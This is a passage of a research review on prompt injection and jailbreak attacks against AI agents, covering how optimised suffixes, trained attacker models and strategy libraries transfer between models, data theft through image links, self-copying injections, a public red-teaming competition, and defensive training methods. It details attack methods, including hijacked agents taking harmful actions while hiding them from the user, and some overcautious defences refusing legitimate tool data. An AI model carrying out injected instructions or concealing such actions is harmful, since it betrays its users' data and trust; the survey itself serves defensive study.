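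There is also no figure for the plain instruction on the larger Qwen models. Chen and colleagues report that it worked 11.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B. A larger model that handles its tools better might carry it out more often, so the strings' own contribution could be well below 22% to 36%. However, all the strings came from one source model. Optimising on several models at once, as Zou and colleagues did for jailbreaks, might produce strings that transfer more easily between model families.

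### Vulnerable and nearly immune targets

In *AnchorRep*, a jailbreak study that covers many more pairs of models, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) built GCG suffixes on 20 open models and tested them on five. Mistral-7B complied with 36% of the harmful requests, while the other four each complied with 1% to 3%. In a larger grid of 19 models, Llama 2 and Llama 3 complied at most 1% of the time when the suffix came from another model, while NeuralChat complied at least 60% of the time whatever the source.

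Transfer depended far more on the target model than on the source model. But a model that resists transferred suffixes can still be vulnerable to other attacks. Suffixes built on Llama 2 itself worked on it 23% of the time, and TAP jailbroke Llama 3 in 50% of cases.

Wertheizer and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations. Within a family, suffixes transferred much more between models with more similar representations (rank correlation 0.91). Between families the correlation was negative (−0.34), so similarity doesn't explain why suffixes transfer from one family to another. This fits the Qwen results and qualifies the earlier finding by Angell and colleagues that jailbreaks transfer better between similar models.

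AnchorRep is a defence that fine-tunes a model so that its representations of harmful requests move away from those of another model. On Mistral it reduced transferred jailbreaks from 36% to about 1%. Wertheizer and colleagues also trained a version without that objective, keeping only the supporting ones, such as one that encourages refusal. That version stopped the transferred jailbreaks too, so the reduction does not prove that shared representations cause transfer, though it also refused far more harmless requests than the full version did.

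### Can a string be optimised too far?

A search that keeps lowering the loss on one case may fit details that matter only there. Wertheizer and colleagues tested this by applying each of 15 jailbreak suffixes to 29 harmful requests it had not been built for, with Mistral-7B as the target. The suffixes worked 51.3% of the time on average. Those with a high final loss, which the search had fitted poorly to their original requests, worked 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss.

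If the two groups cover the whole set, these averages imply that only about three of the 15 suffixes had a high loss. One of those three worked on 27 of the 29 requests and accounts for much of the gap. The suffixes also came from five source models, so the comparison mixes transfer between requests with transfer between models.

In a second experiment, by contrast, longer optimisation helped slightly. Suffixes built on Mistral with ten GCG steps worked on new requests 30% of the time, compared with 36% for those built with 500 steps. A high final loss may therefore reflect the original request or source model rather than a search that stopped early. The 30% result is probably more useful to an attacker, because ten steps take only seconds. Neither experiment involved an agent or a tool call, where success requires a specific action.

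### The same string on a new task

Hofer and colleagues built universal injections using 18 cases from AgentDojo's office, Slack and banking suites, then tested them on the held-out travel suite. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's wrappers worked almost as well on travel tasks as on the training cases, while GCG's strings lost more of their effect. TAP's success rate on travel tasks averaged about 21% across Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. Its rate on GPT-5 was zero, so its rate on Qwen3-4B must have been about 42%. Without a wrapper, the injected instruction almost never worked on travel tasks, so this success came from the wrappers.

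On GPT-5, by contrast, TAP's wrappers never worked on travel, though they did at least as well on new combinations of tasks within the three training suites. A plausible explanation is that the fake system messages that work on Qwen suit flights as easily as bank transfers, while an injection for GPT-5 has to fit the document it appears in. Such an injection is hard to reuse unchanged, but an attacker model can write another to suit a new document.

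Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject suffixes, reused unchanged, with an RL-Hammer attacker that wrote new text for each case. They optimised the suffixes on five banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, using at most 260 queries per suffix. The RL-Hammer attacker was trained on 114 banking tasks with the same target, using 3,900 queries. One test kept a single attacker goal and varied the user's request across 16 banking tasks. The other used eight new pairs of user task and attacker goal from all four AgentDojo suites.

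| Target | Fixed goal, AutoInject | Fixed goal, RL-Hammer | New tasks, AutoInject | New tasks, RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0% | 55.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano (source) | not reported | not reported | 10.0% | 25.0% |

The fixed suffixes did better than the trained attacker, RL-Hammer, on every model except the one both had trained on. On that model, RL-Hammer succeeded on the two banking pairs and failed on the other six, so it had learned to attack banking tasks and little else. A trained attacker therefore doesn't always transfer better than a fixed string. RL-Hammer may also have had too little training, since it used 3,900 queries, about a quarter of the number PISmith used on its text tasks.

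The differences are less certain than they look. In the fixed-goal test, only the result for GPT-4o-mini was statistically significant. For the new tasks, Chen and colleagues write that AutoInject did significantly better on four of the five targets, but their table marks only three of those four results as significant, leaving Gemini 2.0 Flash unmarked. With eight pairs, each pair accounts for 12.5 percentage points.

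Attack success against Gemini 2.5 Flash depended heavily on the test cases. Suffixes from the same source model worked 1.7% of the time in one test and 55.8% in the other, even though the second test looks harder. The plain instruction worked in only 0.5% of cases on the full benchmark, so the suffixes probably had an effect in the second test. They also disrupted the agent, which completed 6.7% of the user tasks in that test, compared with 50% without an attack. Many users would have noticed the disruption. In the fixed-goal test, the agents completed roughly as many user tasks as they did without an attack.

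One suffix, built around a repeated exclamation, worked on as many as 70 task pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues trace it to the examples in the attacker model's prompt, so training had amplified a phrase that the prompt already contained.

### Optimising on a stand-in

In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for readable attack strings using the open model Qwen2.5-7B as a surrogate, without querying the victim model. They tested direct injection, in which the attacker writes the user's message and tries to override the developer's instructions. The tests did not involve agents or tools.

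The method starts with attack texts that people wrote for an online game, splits them into parts and recombines them. It runs 20,000 of the resulting messages on the surrogate and trains a small classifier to distinguish successful messages from failed ones using the surrogate's internal activations. The search then edits a message one token at a time. A second language model, BERT, proposes a replacement that fits the surrounding words, and the search accepts it with a probability that depends on the classifier's score and on how natural the new word is. Occasionally accepting a worse version helps the search avoid getting stuck.

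| Attack text | Qwen2.5-7B (surrogate) | Average on four other models |
|---|---|---|
| GCG string | 58.7% | 8.4% |
| Starting messages, before the search | 58.0% | 41.3% |
| Messages after the search | 71.6% | 44.1% |

The optimised messages transferred far better than the GCG strings, but they had nearly all of that advantage before the search began. The search raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points on the surrogate and only 2.8 on the other models. On GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 23.2% both before and after the search. When Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as the surrogate instead, the search added about 5 points on the other models.

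The search seems to have helped more on two tasks not used to train the classifier, where the average on the same four models rose from 19.7% to 36.1%. A separate set of texts written by human experts averaged 31.5%. Two tasks are too few to show that this would hold generally. It is safer to conclude that, for an attacker without access to the victim, good human-written text is a strong starting point and a large gain on a surrogate may be mostly lost on the real target.

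### One attacker model and six new targets

Yin and colleagues tested their attacker, trained in stages up to GPT-5.6-Terra, on six other models that had no added hardening. They used the full AgentDyn benchmark and no further training. (The same attacker also worked on the hardened SecOPD model.)

| Model under attack | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@10, GitHub tasks | ASR@10, shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
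| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (final training target) | 18.3% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 31.7% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The benchmark's static template never worked on the first five new targets, and the attacker model almost never succeeded before training. These targets therefore don't follow just any injection, and the trained attacker's success came from its training.

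Belonging to the same family as the final training target didn't make a model more vulnerable in this experiment. GPT-5.6-Sol, a close relative of that target, resisted the attacks best, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from another company, was easier to attack than the target. This is the opposite of the pattern for GCG strings. But the two experiments used different tasks, models and search methods, so the contrast can't be attributed entirely to reusing an attacker rather than a string.

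The attacker also received no information about which model it was attacking. Its prompt contained the user's request, the attacker's goal and the place where the text would appear, so it wrote the same kinds of text for every target. It had an advantage over a fixed string because it could fit each text to the case. Yin and colleagues don't report whether the texts that worked on Terra also worked on other targets, which would show how well individual strings transfer.

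The attacker was trained only on GitHub tasks, and how well it transferred to other tasks varied by target model. On GPT-6-Luna, ASR@10 fell from 80.0% on GitHub tasks to 15.0% on shopping tasks, while on DeepSeek it didn't fall. A similar drop appeared on AgentDojo, which wasn't used in training. There, the attacker's ASR@10 against Terra was 29.9% overall, with 91.4% on Slack tasks and 17.7% on office tasks.

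A weak transferred attacker can still be a good starting point for further training. Yin and colleagues continued training theirs on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, and its ASR@10 there rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. It then reached 73.9% on version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection, without any training on that version. The original attacker, which had not been trained on either version, dropped from 35.5% on version 1.2 to 22.0% on version 1.3. The update therefore gave some protection, but much less than a user might expect against an attacker trained on the previous version.

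### A library of attack strategies

Written advice can also carry over. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIMiner, a system from Pennsylvania State University that builds a library of plain-text strategies without changing the attacker model's weights. Each entry describes an approach, with examples, the tasks and models it suits, and the conditions in which it fails. For a new case, one model picks up to three relevant entries, and another writes an injection and revises it for up to ten attempts. A third model then reads the results and updates the library.

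The library came from attacks on GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues then tested it on models not involved in building it, using 30 cases from AgentDojo and 21 from IPIArena, a benchmark that also includes coding and browser agents.

| New target | ASR@10 on IPIArena | ASR@10 on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
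| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The rates for Opus correspond to one success on each benchmark. With so few cases, all the figures are rough. For example, the 61.9% for GPT-5.1 is 13 successes out of 21, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 79%. The abstract also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 42.9% and 40.0%, but that model was one of the training targets, so its results show transfer only to new cases.

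These rates overstate what the library alone can do. Claude Opus 4.7, a strong model, wrote the injections, and it saw whether each attack had worked and read a running summary of earlier attacks on the same target. In a separate test with weaker attacker models, removing both the library and this summary lowered the average success rate on four new targets by 18 to 20 percentage points.

A cleaner test added the library to PAIR, the older search that revises a single text. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o-mini as the target, successes rose from three IPIArena cases (14%) to eleven (52%). The library's advice therefore helped a different attacker model and worked against a new target. Wang and colleagues estimate that querying the target models to build the library cost about $20, excluding the subscription that ran the attacker.

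### Attacking without a single query

If the stranger who emails Maria can't see how her assistant responds, a GCG string would be a poor choice unless it were universal and the stranger had an open model from the same family as her assistant. But the stranger could reuse the string without optimising it again, and even a 1% success rate would give about ten successes across a thousand similar assistants.

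A trained attacker would have a better chance with one email. A single text worked about 21% of the time on average across the six new targets that Yin and colleagues tested, or 11% without DeepSeek. However, they gave their attacker the user's exact request. A stranger could guess a routine request, such as a mail summary, but a wrong guess might make the injection look out of place. RL-Hammer's attacker doesn't need the request, so it suits this situation better, but it transferred poorly in the comparison with AutoInject.

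Sending ten different emails requires no feedback either, but the experiments tested each text separately. Ten suspicious messages in one inbox might make the assistant or Maria more cautious.

PIMiner's success rate falls more without feedback because it can't revise failed attempts. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded on the first attempt in 28.6% of the IPIArena cases and within ten attempts in 42.9%. Even the first attempts could use lessons from earlier cases against the same model, which an attacker without access to the model would not have.

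## Evidence from deployed agents and public competitions

An attacker who can't query an assistant may still succeed if its developer has also published a similar open model. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Imprompter* on two commercial products, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese assistant ChatGLM. They optimised strings on the open models Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4-9B, then entered them unchanged through the products' web interfaces.

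The strings made the assistant pick personal details out of the conversation and write them into the web address of an image. The user's browser then requested the image, an invisible pixel, from the attacker's server, and the request contained the details. The correct output differed for each user, so Fu and colleagues averaged the GCG loss over many sample conversations, each with its own target. They gave extra weight to the fixed opening of the tool call, because one wrong character there would make the attack fail. Starting from the usual row of exclamation marks was unlikely to work for such a demanding target, so they started from a rough natural-language instruction padded with punctuation. They could also exclude English words from the search to hide the string's purpose from human readers.

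They tested the theft of personal data on 25 real conversations about job and visa applications. The last two columns count only cases with a correct call.

| Product and text | Correct tool call | Leaked items that were personal data | Personal data leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, optimised string | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| LeChat, plain instruction | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, first optimised string | 96% | 0% | 0% |
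| ChatGLM, second optimised string | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain instruction | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% |

On LeChat, optimisation made the tool call more reliable but did not improve the choice of data. Over all 25 conversations, the optimised string leaked about 41% of the personal data and the plain instruction about 21%. The first ChatGLM string extracted some personal data from the open model but none from the product. Fu and colleagues suspect the product ran a larger and rather different model.

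In these tests, the string was the user's own message, as if the user had copied a supposedly helpful prompt from a sharing site. Fu and colleagues suggest that an email or web page could also deliver it, but the product tests didn't cover that route. Mistral rated the problem as medium severity and, four days after the researchers reported it, stopped LeChat from displaying external images. This change blocked the data leak but presumably left the model as easy to manipulate as before.

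Fu and colleagues warn that this kind of transfer may be impossible for products with no similar open model. Hofer and colleagues' later results are consistent with this, since their Qwen strings almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, although they tested the models on AgentDojo and not in a product. An attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025 used a readable email instead. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the email looked like an ordinary follow-up to an office meeting and worked in 50% of tests. The user's request in those tests suited the attack because it told ChatGPT to read every source that might concern a new-employee process.

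### A competition with thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. In one, the user asks the assistant for urgent emails, and a marketing message contains instructions to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

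In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply did not reveal the attack. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model judged the reply. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Because of the concealment requirement, these rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action. Gemini did so in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the concealment test. For Opus, 24% passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

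A low success rate per attempt still left many scenarios vulnerable. At least one attack succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition, and against Gemini in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Unlike a stranger emailing Maria, participants saw the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew the exact tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. However, they switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, which may have made some of them more vulnerable. When attacks were re-run on Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without extended reasoning and 30% with it.

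### Transfer from robust and weak models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks that had beaten the most robust models transferred best.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on every model |
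| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues infer that an attack that beats a well-trained model exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while weaker models also fall for cruder tricks. The way attacks were selected could also explain part of the pattern. The 44 attacks on Opus come only from scenarios where somebody beat it, and those may be the easiest scenarios for every model. Participants could also try a text on Opus after it had worked on another model, which would select for texts that transfer. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help separate these explanations.

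About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the whole set, succeeded against Opus. The set included 44 attacks that had already worked on Opus, and if half of them worked again, they would account for 22 of the 67. The success rate was 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage because it was not in the competition and none of the attacks had been written for it.

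One participant found a template that, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The template presents the conversation as a simulation and the injected text as its control panel. Because a person had to adapt it to each case, this is weaker evidence of string transfer than one unchanged text would be. In the re-runs, the most transferable attacks faked tool calls, delimiters or turns in the conversation, and each type succeeded about 30% of the time. Attacks that faked conversation structure also did relatively well in Russinovich's replay of the LLMail-Inject emails.

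### An attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

Developers can test their own agents in ways that outsiders can't. ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, whose agent mode reads pages, clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against this agent.

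While reasoning about an attack, OpenAI's attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns all the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before submitting a final version. Academic attackers such as PISmith and RL-Hammer learn mainly from whether the attack worked, and OpenAI does not show outside users the agent's full reasoning. The company hopes this advantage will let it find weaknesses before anyone else does.

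OpenAI says the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it used some strategies the company's human testers had not found. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email gets the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says its agents should ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending an email, but does not say whether that safeguard was on in the demonstration.

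OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Brave, which makes a competing browser, has warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to such attacks (Fortune, 2025).

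### GPT-Red and its defenders

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more general attacker, which the company trained by self-play against a varied group of defender models that learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Without the second condition, a defender could learn to refuse everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. Depending on the scenario, it may control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. OpenAI used as much computing power on it as on some of its largest post-training runs.

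Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as the best production model of four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so the drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. In direct injection, the attacker usually writes the user's message, so the result may not carry over to instructions in a stranger's email. For indirect injection, OpenAI reports only that its latest model scores above 97% on several of its own tests with developer tools and browsing.

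GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The test scenarios were new, but Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI does not describe retraining GPT-Red against the finished model. Another attacker could therefore succeed much more often. Yin and colleagues' far smaller attacker, trained against other GPT-5.6 models but never against Sol, succeeded against Sol in 2.9% of single attempts on AgentDyn. Those were indirect injections in different tasks, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but an outsider with modest resources could still find attacks that worked.

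OpenAI also credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of direct injection, in which the text imitates the model's own reasoning. The success rate of these attacks reached at least 95% on GPT-5.1 and is below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. People may have found the idea independently, since fake reasoning was the most successful strategy in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where it worked in 4.3% of attempts that used it.

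### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI recreated that competition internally and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In the audit by Nasr and colleagues, however, people as a group beat every scenario, while the automatic search did not beat them all.

The 13% is hard to reconcile with the published competition results. Dziemian and colleagues report that Opus had the smallest share of scenarios with at least one successful attack, at 35%, so GPT-5.1's share should have been at least that high. OpenAI must have used different scenarios or human attempts, or counted successes differently. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts each side had. The gap between 84% and 13% suggests that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but it doesn't show by how much GPT-Red would beat a crowd with the same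 number of attempts.

A second test was closer to a real attack. Andon Labs had built an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and developed its attacks on a simulated copy that exposed the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. As with *Imprompter*, an attack developed on a substitute worked on the real system. However, the copy closely matched the target, and the test covered only one vending machine.

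GPT-Red attacked OpenAI's coding agent Codex in ten data-theft scenarios and succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 guided only by a prompt. Codex ran on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, so this test provides little evidence of how GPT-Red would do against a stronger model.

OpenAI has kept GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as too effective to release. Outsiders can attack the released GPT-5.6 models, as Yin and colleagues did, but they can't rerun GPT-Red, inspect the private benchmarks or check OpenAI's statement that the training left ordinary abilities unaffected. OpenAI acknowledges that further self-play has uncovered new threats to existing models, and it still uses human testers, outside testers and monitoring.

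### Injections that copy themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed attacks that also get the agent to pass the injection on. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes an email that gets an assistant to quote the entire message in its reply. The reply carries the hidden instruction to the recipient, whose own assistant may read it. In another example, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file.

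OpenAI found these attacks in June, after adding self-copying to the attacker's goals. It saw them only in simulated tool calls. Cross notes that the published examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents infecting one another. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of the goals in GPT-Red's training, so that future models are exposed to such attacks before release.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, had already built a self-replicating prompt that spread between email assistants in their experiments. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, the security company Radware also found an attack on ChatGPT's connections to email and storage that could spread like a worm, and OpenAI patched it in December 2025.

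Withholding GPT-Red offers limited protection against this kind of attack. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that an attacker in the style of GPT-Red found the email and file versions, but GPT-5.5, already a production model, found a more elaborate version while running in Codex. That version led an agent through a series of Slack messages.

### Figures for other developers' models

Robustness figures for models from Anthropic, Google and Meta come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank those models against OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, targeted attacks succeed against Claude Opus 4.5 "more than three times out of ten attempts". This probably means that at least one of ten attempts succeeds in over 30% of cases, since only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the same model in the public competition. If attempts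 were independent, a success rate of 3.5% per attempt would be enough to reach 30%.

Kurakin et al. and Nasr et al. found that the results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's hardened model, Meta-SecAlign, also depend heavily on the attacker's method and number of queries. Meta-SecAlign is the easiest of these models for outsiders to check because its weights are public.

### Attacks in use

OpenAI writes in its March 2026 article on agent design that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people. An early attack might place a direct order to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, while later ones give a plausible business reason for the action, as the 2025 office email did. According to OpenAI, filters meant to separate malicious text from ordinary text usually miss these fully developed attacks, because detecting them is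 like detecting a lie without knowing the facts.

This description doesn't fit the gibberish that GCG typically produces, but people didn't necessarily write the attacks by hand, because TAP and attackers trained by reinforcement learning also produce plausible office prose. Attackers may not need automatic search anyway, since one person's template worked in 21 of the competition's scenarios.

According to OpenAI, most attacks on ChatGPT try to send private information from a conversation to a third party, and most of those it knows about fail because the model refuses. When the model complies, a separate check looks for private information in the outgoing web address and either blocks the request or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI gives no counts of attempts or successes. Its account also covers only attacks it noticed, and the competition showed that a hijacked agent can often reply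 to the user with no sign that anything went wrong.

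## Defences built to withstand optimised attacks

The developers of StruQ and SecAlign made their training attacks from a few templates, such as an instruction placed at the end of a document or a forged end to the user's task. They fixed these templates before training, and Nasr and colleagues blame that for the failure of the hardened models in their audit. A developer can instead have an attacker model write new injections during training, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

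An attacker model can generate attacks against the undefended model, and the defender then trains on those attacks. This takes relatively little compute, but it doesn't search for weaknesses that remain after the training. If the attacker and defender train together, as GPT-Red and its defenders do, the attacker has to find new attacks each time the defender learns to resist the old ones.

Training a model on generated attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. In a pilot experiment for *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on fixed templates plus attacks that RL-Hammer had generated against it. The average success rate of templates not seen in training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one of them rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RL-Hammer's attacks were mostly variations on two familiar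 templates. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 49.5% compared with 61.9%.

### Checking actions against the user's request

RETA, the defence that He and colleagues later built, trains the agent to justify each tool call before making it. The agent writes out whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether the planned call follows from the user's request alone. An attacker can keep rewording an email but can't change what the user asked for, so the request is a steadier basis for the decision than the email's wording.

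An attacker model first writes injections for AgentDyn tasks and tests them on the undefended agent. The defender then trains by reinforcement learning on every injection that worked. It earns separate rewards for not carrying out the attacker's task, for completing the user's task, and for sound reasoning, which a judge model rates.

He et al. compared partial versions of this training on 40 AgentDojo cases. They ran a genetic search against each trained model, using the settings from the audit by Nasr et al.

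| Training for Qwen3-4B | ASR, genetic search | ASR, unseen templates | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 33.3% | 61.9% |
| Fixed attacks only | 50.0% | 26.0% | 44.3% |
| Generated attacks | 17.5% | 4.2% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA | 7.5% | 2.9% | 60.8% |

Replacing fixed attacks with generated ones cut the number of broken cases from 20 to 7. Adding the reasoning and the separate rewards cut it further to 3, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. The 4.2% in the third row needs checking. The paper reports the same result on unseen templates, and the same share of user tasks completed under attack, for a differently trained model in another experiment, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

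Six adaptive attacks, including TAP, AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith, succeeded against RETA an average of 2.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 12.5% and 5.0% against Meta-SecAlign's method. All six revised their texts in response to the defended agent's behaviour, but they may have been weak. On Llama with no defence, they averaged only 14.2%, barely more than the 13.5% for fixed templates, even though He and colleagues had chosen the 40 cases because they were vulnerable.

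RETA reduced the agent's performance only slightly when there was no attack. But under adaptive attack, the Qwen agent completed 55.8% of user tasks with RETA, 69.2% with Meta-SecAlign's method and 57.5% with no defence. He et al. found that the agent sometimes rejected information that the user's task needed, just because it came from a tool. In other failures, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. The security reward depends only on the outcome of the whole run, not on whether each action follows from the reasoning before it.

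### Many copies of one attack

Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer kept repeating itself even when it was rewarded for varied wording. RETA therefore compares the strategies behind the injections rather than their wording.

A language model reads each injection and describes in a sentence or two how it makes the attacker's task look like something the agent should do, for example by listing it as an unfinished item. An embedding model converts this description into a vector. Dictionary learning then looks for a small set of basic strategies from which all the descriptions can be rebuilt. If the columns of X are the description vectors, the columns of V the basic strategies, and A the amounts of each strategy in each description, the procedure minimises

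½ ‖X − VA‖² + α ‖A‖₁.

The first term is large when the basic strategies reproduce the descriptions poorly, and the second is large when descriptions need many strategies at once. The parameter α sets the balance between the two terms.

For each new injection, the program finds the basic strategies that best reproduce it, and a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain it. The attacker's diversity reward is

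1 − (rating − 1) / 4,

so a familiar strategy earns nothing and a completely unexplained one earns 1. Every 50 training steps, the program adds successful attacks with ratings of 1 or 2 to its archive and learns the dictionary again. Repeating a new strategy therefore soon stops paying.

The reward made the attacks more varied. The average explained score, measured against a fixed dictionary on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.66 over five phases of training with the reward and rose from 0.80 to 0.86 without it. The benefit to the defender is less clear. He and colleagues trained a new defender on each phase's attacks and tested it with an unseen template. The template's success rate fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. Most of the improvement with the reward reflects the high starting rate, and by the last phase the two rates differed by only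 five points.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that tested what happens when the training attacks lack variety. Researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, the three universities that produced RETA, ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks, then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks.

| Source of the training attacks | Tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Highest ASR after retraining |
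|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The last column gives the most successful of three attacks that the retrained models had not seen. The larger collection produced the weaker defence here and in three of the researchers' four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because by their measure both collections stopped adding much variety early in training. Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. RETA's dictionary uses the same principle, though the two measures may differ in detail.

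The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The two rates correspond to 19 and 11 cases out of 40, a gap that could be due to chance, and a fair coin would land heads at least three times in four tosses 31% of the time. The collections also differ in more than variety, and RL-Hammer's attacks may have resembled the test attacks more closely. Training on two equally large samples from one tool, one varied and one repetitive, would be a cleaner test. Both models in the comparison were retrained, so it doesn't show that retraining on repetitive attacks is worse than no retraining.

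The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how thoroughly a developer has tested an agent. *AutoPI* (2026), which introduces an attack method, recommends also measuring coverage, which is how many different ways of building an injection the attacker can get to work.

According to Zorz, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that revised their texts over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable cases. After hardening, the Qwen agent completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks (64.95%), up from 60 (61.86%).

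### Feedback on every token

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed templates but changes how the model learns from them. A model that reads an email containing an injected instruction may summarise the email, as the user asked, and then start to forward it, as the attacker instructed. SecAlign's method and GRPO evaluate a response as a whole, so their feedback can't identify which part was wrong.

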